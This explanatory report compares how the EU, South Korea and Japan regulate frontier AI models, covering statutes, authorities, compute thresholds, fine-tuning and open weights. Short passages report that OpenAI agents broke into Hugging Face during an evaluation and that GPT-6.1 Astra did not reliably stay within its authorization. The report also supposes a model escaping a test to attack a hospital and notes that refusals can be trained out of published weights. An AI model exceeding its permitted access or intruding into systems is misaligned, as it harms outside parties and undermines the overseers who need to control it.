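# How the EU, South Korea and Japan regulate frontier general-purpose AI models

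## The three regimes in outline

The European Union, South Korea and Japan each have an AI statute, but they treat the most capable AI models very differently. EU law places enforceable duties on the companies that build these models. Korean law does the same for a narrower group of systems, with much smaller fines. Japan's statute carries no penalties, and the government relies on guidance and the research of an AI Safety Institute. The differences matter most for a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by attacking a country's essential computer networks.

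### General-purpose models and the worry about a few of them

In the EU's terminology, a general-purpose AI model performs a wide range of distinct tasks, such as writing, translating, programming and reading images, and can be built into many products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. "Frontier model" is a looser term for a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and it has no legal meaning.

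A frontier general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, the network predicts each next fragment of enormous quantities of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. After trillions of fragments, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. In the second stage, the developer uses worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to turn this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The total amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in single steps called floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to the model's capability. Both the EU and Korea use it as a first filter,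 at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively.

Developers don't program a model's abilities one at a time, so they have to find out what it can do by testing it, and they sometimes miss things. This complicates regulation, since the company that trained a model may not know how dangerous it is, and an outside authority will usually know less.

A developer can release a finished model in several ways. It can put the model in its own product, such as a chatbot. It can sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model while the model stays on computers the developer controls. Or it can publish the weights as a file for anyone to download and run. With a product or an API, the developer can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off. It can do none of this once people run the published weights themselves. They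 can copy the file and retrain the model to remove its refusals, and no order to the developer will recover the copies. A developer may also use a new model internally for some time before any release, when outsiders may not know that it exists.

Most general-purpose models cause little concern, but the few most capable ones do, because the skills that make them useful would also help an attacker. A model that helps a virologist plan an experiment, or an engineer find flaws in software, can do the same for someone who intends harm. Many of these models also now run as agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the large-scale harms that developers must address include cyber offence, loss of human control over an AI, chemical,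 biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation, and dangers to fundamental rights. Not all of these are catastrophes in the ordinary sense, and specialists disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Cyber offence is probably the least hypothetical. Tech Policy Press, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a European trade association, the Digital SME Alliance, on "the first autonomous intrusion on record", which happened days before the Commission gained the power to fine model developers.

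### The three statutes

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates AI systems by their use, banning some uses and imposing heavy duties on others that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring or law enforcement. A separate part covers general-purpose models whatever their use, in two tiers. Every provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the upper tier, must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm.

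These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before those powers began. For most businesses, the main change was a delay of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over model providers, which are set out in Articles 91 to 93. If anything, the Omnibus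 tightens supervision of frontier developers. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it brings certain AI systems under the same authority as the underlying model when one company provides both.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists it as Law No. 20676, enacted on 21 January 2025 and in force from 22 January 2026. Much of the Act is industrial policy that supports research, data infrastructure and start-ups. The regulatory part has three tracks, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The first two set transparency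 duties for generative AI and wider governance duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy and health care. The third, relevant here, sets safety duties for frontier systems, usually called high-performance AI.

The Act leaves much of the detail to an Enforcement Decree, which took effect on the same day, and to ministerial notices. The science ministry has also published guidelines on five subjects, including advanced AI safety, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing by the US International Trade Administration. For a grace period of at least one year, the ministry is largely refraining from investigations and fines.

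In January 2026, The Korea Herald reported that Korean officials called the frontier duties in Korea's Act a world first. That is hard to accept, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months, even if nobody could yet enforce them. The newspaper also contrasted Korea's technical threshold with an EU approach based on applications, which fairly describes the EU AI Act's high-risk rules but omits its rules on models.

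Japan's parliament passed its law, often called the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025. The official translation, the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), has 28 articles in four chapters, and most of them give tasks to the government. Article 13 requires it to issue guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to offer guidance and advice. The main provision for companies is Article 7, which requires anyone who develops or uses AI in business to cooperate with government measures, but no article sets a penalty for refusing. The Act does not mention general-purpose models, training compute or catastrophic risk. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes it as a "fundamental law", which in Japan means a statute that sets basic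 policy and leaves room for more specific laws later.

Two documents from December 2025 add some detail to the policy. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), dated 19 December, encourages voluntary efforts and deliberately sets no single standard for what counts as appropriate. The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December, sets out national policy. The government is to revise the plan at least once a year, and its priorities are mostly industrial. In the draft 2026 AI budget summarised by White & Case, AI governance receives 1.1 billion yen out of 502.7 billion, or about 0.2 percent.

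All three regimes cover foreign companies. Otherwise they would miss nearly all frontier developers, most of which are American or Chinese. Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Korean Act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, and requires those above certain sizes to appoint a local representative. The Japanese guideline also addresses overseas businesses, but can only encourage them to follow it.

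### Who administers them

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the responsible body in the EU. A definition accompanying *Article 75* of the EU AI Act equates the AI Office with the Commission throughout the Act, so a fine on a developer is formally a Commission decision. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises on which models carry systemic risk and how to evaluate them. The Commission appointed the panel's members for two years on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

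Korea's authority is the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which can inspect companies and issue corrective orders. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing an inspection and disobeying an order among the grounds for a fine. In Japan, the Prime Minister chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters, and every other minister is a member. It drafts the Basic Plan and coordinates ministries. It may ask a company for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary", but the Japanese Act gives it no means of compelling an answer.

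Korea and Japan also each have an AI safety institute. Neither institute is a regulator, though they are often mistaken for regulators. The Korea Herald, for example, wrote that the Korean AISI "will oversee" safety assessments, but MSIT does that. The Korean AISI opened in November 2024, before the Act passed. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the institute's task under the Act is to research and analyse safety risks. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urged legislators to amend Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use, which suggests that its statutory role is modest.

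The Japanese AISI is even further from being a regulator. The AI Promotion Act does not mention it. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute assists the government with research, evaluation methods and standards, and works on directives from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers, compared with roughly 200 at its British counterpart. It describes itself as a "virtual organization" with layered governance that makes quick responses difficult. The Basic Plan calls for doubling the staff and for technical evaluation of AI models, which would improve the institute's technical work but would not let it give orders to developers.

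| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | AI Act (2024) | AI Basic Act (2025) | AI Promotion Act (2025) |
| In force | 1 August 2024; model duties from 2 August 2025 | 22 January 2026 | In full from 1 September 2025 |
| Enforcement against frontier developers | From 2 August 2026 | Largely on hold during the grace period | No penalties |
| Responsible body | European Commission, through its AI Office | MSIT | AI Strategic Headquarters (policy only) |
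| Expert body, without power to give orders | Scientific Panel | Korean AISI | Japanese AISI |

### Statutes, delegated rules, codes and guidelines

Much confusion about these regimes comes from treating every official document as law. Four kinds of document are in play:

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and any duties in it bind the people it covers.
- A delegated rule is one that the executive makes under a power in a statute, and it binds too, within the limits of that power.
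- A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies may choose to sign, sometimes as a way of showing that they comply with a statute.
- A guideline is official advice, and ignoring it breaks no law by itself.

A document's name does not always show its legal status. In the EU, "regulation" can mean a statute, such as the AI Act, or a delegated rule, such as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission obtains access to models and conducts proceedings against their providers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU code) is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding.

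South Korea's decree is legally binding, but its guidelines are not. The Ministry of Science and ICT prepared the decree to specify matters that the Act delegates to it, and a rule of that sort is law. Eichen calls both interpretive and not legally binding, which is true only of the guidelines. Japan has a statute and guidelines, but no delegated rule that binds developers.

### What it takes to constrain a dangerous model

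A law can be long and strict and still do nothing about a particular model. To constrain one that could contribute to a catastrophe, it has to meet six conditions:

1. It covers the model. The model falls within the legal definitions, and so does the company behind it.
2. It reaches the risk. Rules on deepfakes or copyright are no use against a model that can help design a pathogen.
3. It obliges the developer to act, for example by assessing the danger and reducing it.
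4. The authority learns of the danger, through its own tests, the developer's reports, a whistleblower or some other channel.
5. The authority can stop the model, by blocking its release, restricting its use or having it withdrawn.
6. The power is likely to be used, which depends on staff, expertise and political will.

Strength on one condition does not make up for failure on another. When the Korean Act took effect, MSIT believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the frontier duties, so those duties applied to nobody, however well drafted they were. Japan's statute, by contrast, covers practically any AI developer but requires very little of them.

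If a company takes its legal duties seriously and judges its own model correctly, the conditions of coverage, reach and obligation may be enough, because the company will fix the problem before any official hears of it. The authority's knowledge, its power to stop a model and its readiness to use that power matter when a company misjudges the danger, conceals it or refuses to act.

Companies often follow guidance that nobody can enforce, to protect their reputation or their relations with a government, and Japan's approach relies on this. One could therefore object that this sets the bar too high. But companies cooperate voluntarily only as long as they find it worthwhile, and they are most likely to stop when a competitor is about to release something better.

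Timing complicates the last three conditions. If an authority learns of a danger a month after release, it can still have a model switched off if the developer offers it only through an API. But if the developer has published the weights, the order stops only the developer's own copy, not the copies others have already downloaded.

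## Models, systems and the moment a rule begins to apply

An AI model is a trained network, in practice a very large file of weights and the code that runs it. An AI system is a working product that contains a model, along with an interface, standing instructions, filters that screen requests and answers, and often tools such as a web browser.

Suppose a company trains one model, puts it in a public chatbot and sells access to it through an API. A small firm uses the API to build a tool that summarises patient records for doctors. The chatbot and the medical tool use the same weights, but they are separate systems that have different filters, serve different users and are run by different companies. The API is mainly a channel for supplying the model to others.

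A law about dangerous capabilities could apply to the model or to the system built around it. A model's knowledge of virology is stored in its weights, so every product that uses the model has it, and checking the model once is simpler than checking each product. But the same weights can do far more damage in an agent with network access and someone's passwords than in a translation app, and many safeguards, such as filters, aren't part of the weights.

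### What each law attaches to

The EU attaches its frontier duties to the model. Its definition of a general-purpose model applies however the model reaches the market (European Union, 2024). Article 55 places these duties on the provider of any such model with systemic risk. In the example, the developer owes them once, for the weights. The medical firm's duties concern its own tool, so it doesn't have to find out whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen.

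Korea's frontier duties apply to AI systems. Article 32 requires an AI business operator to ensure the safety of "an AI system" whose cumulative training computation reaches the threshold, according to the full translation by the Seoul law professor Sangchul Park in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). CSET's translation defines an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions for a given objective, with varying autonomy. ECIPE notes in *Korea's New AI Law* that the Act does not single out general-purpose AI. The frontier duties could therefore also cover a narrow system trained with enough computation.

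This wording fits badly with a compute threshold, because training computation is a property of a model. The trade association BSA (2026) raised the problem in August, in comments on the ministry's draft notice on implementing Article 32. BSA pointed out that one language model may be part of hundreds of systems, and that neither the Act nor the draft makes clear whether the duties apply to models or systems. It asked the ministry to specify models. BSA has an interest here, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, but the ambiguity is real. On a literal reading, a developer can't be sure whether the safety results it submits for its chatbot also cover its coding agent. BSA expects a working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 to consider the question.

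Japan's Act defines neither term. Article 2 defines only "AI-related technology", roughly the technology needed to reproduce human cognition, inference and judgment by artificial means, together with information-processing systems that use it. This covers model weights, chatbots and medical tools. The definition would be too broad for a statute with penalties, but here it only determines who has to cooperate with government policy.

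### Building on someone else's model

In the EU, the original developer normally keeps the model duties when another company builds on its work, and the second company takes on the duties for the system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an exception for cases where the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. A company that then brings the model into the EU inside its own product takes on the model duties too. That would be a serious burden for a small firm, because it has probably never seen the training data or the developer's test results.

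Korea distinguishes development operators, which develop and provide AI, from utilisation operators, which provide products or services that use another company's AI. Cooley warns that these categories don't match the EU's "provider" and "deployer" (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work). Park points out that the ministry's guideline on high-impact AI treats an organisation that only uses a product as a "user". The Act protects users and the guideline places no operator's duties on them. A hospital that bought the medical tool would therefore have duties as a deployer in the EU but be a protected user in Korea. Park objects that this makes developers protect sophisticated organisations that often have more practical control over the system than the developers do.

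Article 32 refers only to "an AI business operator", which could cover both the developer and the medical firm. The draft notice is narrower. According to BSA, it places the frontier duties on whoever develops a covered AI, and on any operator whose "substantial modification" brings an AI within scope. A firm that only sends requests through an API would then have no duties under Article 32.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a new Article 75(1), which gives the AI Office sole charge of a system when it and the model inside it have the same developer, or developers in the same corporate group. The AI Office is therefore responsible for the chatbot in the example, while a national authority is responsible for the small firm's medical tool.

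National authorities still supervise systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, and products already under EU product-safety law. A national authority would therefore supervise a medical device even if the model's developer made it. The AI Office also takes over supervision of any system inside a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the underlying model.

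This arrangement improves supervision of a frontier developer's own agent, because the AI Office can examine the weights together with the tools, filters and permissions around them. The Omnibus lets it order access to the system as well as to the model. If a different company builds the agent, supervision again splits between the AI Office and a national authority. Where the AI Office is in charge, a national authority that suspects a breach can ask it to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

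### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, usually to adapt it to a particular task. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that excludes most fine-tuning.

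If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP modifying it to cross the threshold, which is enough to train a model in the EU's upper tier from scratch. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that when the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

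A company whose modification crosses the threshold has to document only that modification if the original model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The test applies only to companies or people other than the original provider. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's position, if the original provider continues training its own model, before or after release, the result counts as the same model no matter how much computation the provider adds.

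The one-third test is worth having because it spares thousands of small companies from duties they could not meet. But computation is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. Someone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally. Under the guidelines, that person does not become the provider of a new model, although the modified model may be much more useful to an attacker.

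The Korean draft instead adds the computation together. According to BSA, the total includes all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, except computation that did not materially improve performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 10^25. The total reaches the threshold of 10^26, so if the AI also meets the decree's other conditions, the second company must fulfil every duty under Article 32. The first company has no duties under that article because its own model was below the threshold. In the EU, the second company would not count as a provider, since it added only about 11 percent of the original computation.

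BSA objects that this places the whole burden on the party that knows least about how the model was developed. Article 32 requires risk assessment over the entire lifecycle, and a fine-tuner can't examine training decisions it never saw. BSA wants to limit the modifier's duties to the risks of its own changes. It also wants to keep those risks from passing automatically to the original developer, and another trade association, CCIA (2025), had made a similar point about Korea's high-impact rules. Both arguments have some force, but together they could mean that nobody has to assess the finished model as a whole, if the original developer answers only for a model below the threshold and the modifier only for its changes.

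The draft may also not cover someone who removes the refusal behavior from a model that is already above the threshold. As BSA describes it, the modification clause covers only a company whose changes bring an AI into scope. The ministry could still argue that the modified version is a new AI with a new developer.

### Downloadable weights

Under the AI Act, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, so a company that publishes weights in the EU is a provider. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for free and open-source models if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute them. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses this relief by charging for commercial use or, in most cases, by collecting personal data in return for access, and that models with systemic risk never qualify.

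In the EU, the publisher of a frontier model must meet all the duties for frontier models. But someone else who later modifies a copy using little compute takes on no model duties, so the model rules must have nearly all their effect before the model is published online.

No article heading in the official English version of the Korean Act (KLRI, 2026) refers to open-source models. Someone who publishes weights probably does "develop and provide" AI. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users (FairNow, *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*), so a foreign developer could be covered when people in Korea download the weights. But a file of weights isn't obviously an "AI system", because someone still has to install it, connect it to other software and put it to use. The Korean wording could matter most for open-weight models, and BSA's proposal to attach the duties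 to models would remove the doubt.

### When the duties begin

EU law's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2 more broadly excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions (Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the article in its current form). Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or for free.

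Before a rule begins to apply, a developer can have a model write its software, run its experiments and help train the next model. Such use can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the model duties don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, provided the use doesn't affect people's rights. (Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation, but they can't override its articles.) A model that helps run the company's public chatbot service would not qualify, because that work is essential to a service for others. The recital also describes the research exclusion more narrowly than the articles do. In the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers models used before release "for the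 sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", which would not include everyday office work.

Between these two passages, the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. One can read this as removing the internal-use exemption for frontier models. It is harder to read it as also removing the research exclusion, which comes next and makes no exception for these models.

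Article 55 offers better support for early duties because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The EU code goes further by committing its signatories to appropriate measures along the entire lifecycle, including development before release. Orrick's summary is consistent with this, because it treats everything the provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

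These provisions are compatible if the duties become enforceable on release and then also cover the model's earlier development. A developer that intends to sell a model in the EU therefore has to assess it before release, or it will be in breach on the first day. If a developer never intends to release a model, the text gives the Commission little power over that developer, unless its internal use of the model goes beyond research or supports a service for customers.

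Korea's Act, unlike the EU's, has no exemption for research or for testing before release. Article 4, on scope, excludes only AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, and Article 32 refers to the whole lifecycle. The definition of an operator partly makes up for the missing exemption. A development operator develops *and provides* AI, so a laboratory that has provided nothing to anyone is not yet an operator. According to Park, the ministry's guideline on high-impact AI also leaves out companies that use AI internally to develop what they need for their own business.

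The harder case is a company that already sells one AI product and is testing another. It is certainly an operator. Article 32 requires "an AI business operator" to ensure the safety of any system above the threshold, without limiting this duty to systems the operator has provided. Read literally, this covers the unreleased system. The ministry would probably read it more narrowly, given how it has treated internal use elsewhere, but no case has tested the point.

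Japan's Act covers research and development as well as use, and sets no specific moment at which it begins to apply. The December 2025 guideline also covers both, as its title indicates. The government therefore expects developers to follow the guideline from the start of a project.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September over safety concerns, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal safety tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the network produced by the first stage of training, for further work.

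The European Commission's guidelines treat GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, as one model if they share a pre-training run. The version number suggests that they do, but doesn't prove it. If they do, and if OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra in the EU, the model is already on the market and the duties already apply, including to versions that no customer has seen. OpenAI could reply that the guidelines aren't law, and that weights that never left the company are still in research. I wouldn't expect the Commission to accept that, since it would let a provider avoid its duties for each new version until launch day.

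If GPT-6.1 came from a fresh run, OpenAI's position is much stronger, because the model never reached the market and both the definition and Article 2 exclude research before release. The Commission could point to the word "development" in Article 55 and to the recital's statement that systemic-risk models are always subject to the duties. Its argument would be better if OpenAI's staff had used the model for ordinary work or to run services for customers. Otherwise the duties would probably begin only when OpenAI releases this model or a later version of it. This is rather perverse, because a model from a fresh run has the least familiar abilities, yet it has the weakest legal coverage while its developer is finding out what it can do.

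The argument for applying Korean law to GPT-6.1 is that OpenAI already provides AI in Korea, Article 32 has no research exemption, and a model under test with tools and permissions is a system by any ordinary definition. The arguments against seem stronger to me. OpenAI has not provided GPT-6.1 to anyone, the ministry tends to leave internal use alone, and the law covers conduct abroad only if it affects Korea's market or users. "Users" are those who receive an AI product or service, so if the model escaped from a test and attacked a Korean hospital, the hospital would not be a user. The ministry would have to argue that the attack affected the domestic market. The model would also have to meet the compute threshold and the decree's other conditions.

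Japan's definition clearly covers GPT-6.1, whether or not OpenAI releases it. The Japanese parliament arguably did not have in mind a model in an American laboratory that nobody in Japan can use, but this makes little practical difference because the statute has no penalties.

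## Training-compute thresholds and designation

The EU's systemic-risk duties and Korea's safety duties apply only to the most powerful AI, so both laws need a way to identify it, preferably before the public can use it. Both begin with the amount of computation used in training.

The reasons for using a compute threshold are mostly practical. A developer knows how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips and money. Outsiders can roughly check the figure against the company's data centres and chip purchases. On the whole, larger training runs have also produced more capable models. Testing a model's capabilities gives better evidence, but nobody can do it until the model exists, and the results depend on the testers' skill and patience. A compute threshold also lets university groups and start-ups see immediately that the rules are unlikely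 to apply to them, because a training run of that size costs millions of dollars.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much, so the total is about 6 FLOP per weight per token, which gives C ≈ 6ND.

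N counts only active weights because many recent models consist of separate "experts" and send each token through just a few of them. Take an invented model that has 1 trillion weights, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is 20 percent above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but 12 percent of Korea's threshold of 10^26. Counting all 1 trillion weights instead of only the active ones would give 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly put the model above the Korean threshold too. To reach 10^26, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens with the same number of active weights, or could roughly triple both numbers, to 290 billion active weights and 58 trillion tokens.

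A second estimate is based on the hardware. If the developer has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed, the hypothetical model takes about 17 days to train. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take nearly five months.

The formula leaves out some of the compute used after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates many attempts at a problem and is trained to make the good ones more likely. Generating these attempts takes another 2 FLOP per active weight per token, in addition to the compute used to train on them. If the hypothetical model generates 5 trillion tokens this way and trains on all of them, generation and training together add 4 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.6 × 10^25.

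South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a total number of operations, however long the training takes. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* and one passage in an English translation of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both give the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would require 100 billion of the chips described above.

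### How a model enters the EU's upper tier

The EU's legal test is capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute is evidence of this. If a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to show otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, but so far it has left it at 10^25. (Its guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that something is a general-purpose model at all.)

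The guidelines count the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the first stage of training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data (text that a model writes for use in training). They exclude safety tests that add nothing to the model's capabilities. The provider can base its estimate on the formula or on its hardware, and the Commission accepts a margin of error of 30 percent. An honest estimate for the hypothetical model at 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore fall on either side of the threshold.

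The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the test or the provider learns that it will. The provider usually learns this before the model meets the test, because it decides on the model's size and the amount of data before training starts. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the total training compute before the main run begins. If a developer intends to sell the model in the EU, the Commission should therefore be notified well before release. If the provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model another way, the Commission can designate the model itself.

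With its notification, a provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer of the invented model might submit test results showing that training wasted much of the computation and that the model is far weaker than its rivals. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

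Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, a provider can more easily argue that an unchanged model doesn't belong in the upper tier as competing models improve. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it is a poor way to account for catastrophic risk, because a model that can usefully help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out.

The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier by decision, however little computation its training used. It can act on its own initiative or after the Scientific Panel sends it a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for such a decision:

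- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
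- the number of registered end users

The European Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk is the main safeguard against small models with dangerous abilities. It also helps when a provider has miscounted its training compute. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced designating any model below the threshold. Outsiders therefore have to infer which models are in this category from compute estimates and developers' disclosures.

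### Korea's three conditions

The Korean Act mentions only computation and leaves the figure to a presidential decree, as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains. When MSIT drafted the decree, it chose California's threshold of 10^26 over the EU's 10^25, citing both in its November 2025 announcement. It also planned to apply further criteria, based on the state of the technology and the level of risk, to systems above the threshold.

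The final decree turned these factors into conditions. It is Presidential Decree No. 36053, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) summarises Article 24 of the decree as covering AI that

1. used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative computation in training,
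2. applies state-of-the-art AI technology, and
3. raises a concern of broad and serious effects on people's fundamental rights.

A system has to meet all three conditions, Digital Today reports. The third condition covers more than discrimination and privacy, because the ministry's material on impact assessments includes the rights to life and health among its examples of fundamental rights. A model that could help cause an epidemic or shut down hospitals would therefore meet the third condition. The wording requires only a concern about such effects, so a system can meet this condition before any harm occurs.

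The second condition is harder to apply because the Korean adjective that Shin & Kim use, 최첨단, is a superlative that could mean either the single best technology available or the current generation. On a strict reading, a system could drop out of the rules when a competitor overtakes it. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models has the same weakness, but in Korea the ministry cannot compensate by designating a system that fails one of the conditions.

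The two mechanisms therefore treat the same model very differently:

| Training compute | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^25 FLOP | Upper tier only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models | No frontier duties |
| Above 10^25 but below 10^26 FLOP | Presumed to be in the upper tier; the provider can rebut this | No frontier duties |
| 10^26 FLOP or more | Same presumption | Frontier duties only if the system meets the other two conditions |

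In the EU, a company that crosses the threshold bears the burden of argument. In Korea, a company that crosses the threshold can still argue that its system isn't state-of-the-art or doesn't threaten fundamental rights, and the ministry would have to disprove both claims. The ministry published guidelines on 22 January 2026 on how to determine which systems are covered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, but guidelines alone can't settle such a dispute.

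It is also unclear whether the decree may legally add conditions at all. Article 32 lets the decree set the compute threshold, but doesn't clearly let it exempt systems above that threshold because they are old or seem harmless. A court could find that the ministry exceeded its powers under the Act, in which case compute alone would determine which systems are covered. Nobody seems to have brought such a challenge, though, and the companies that the extra conditions protect have no reason to.

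### The ministry's claim that no model qualified

In January 2026, The Korea Herald reported that the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. ZDNet Korea reported on 22 January only that no domestic model met them, which is a much easier claim to defend.

The broader claim is hard to reconcile with published estimates of training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, both released in 2025. Each figure is more than four times the Korean threshold. These are outside estimates, not company disclosures, and could be well off. But both models would fall below the threshold only if Epoch had overestimated each by a factor of more than four.

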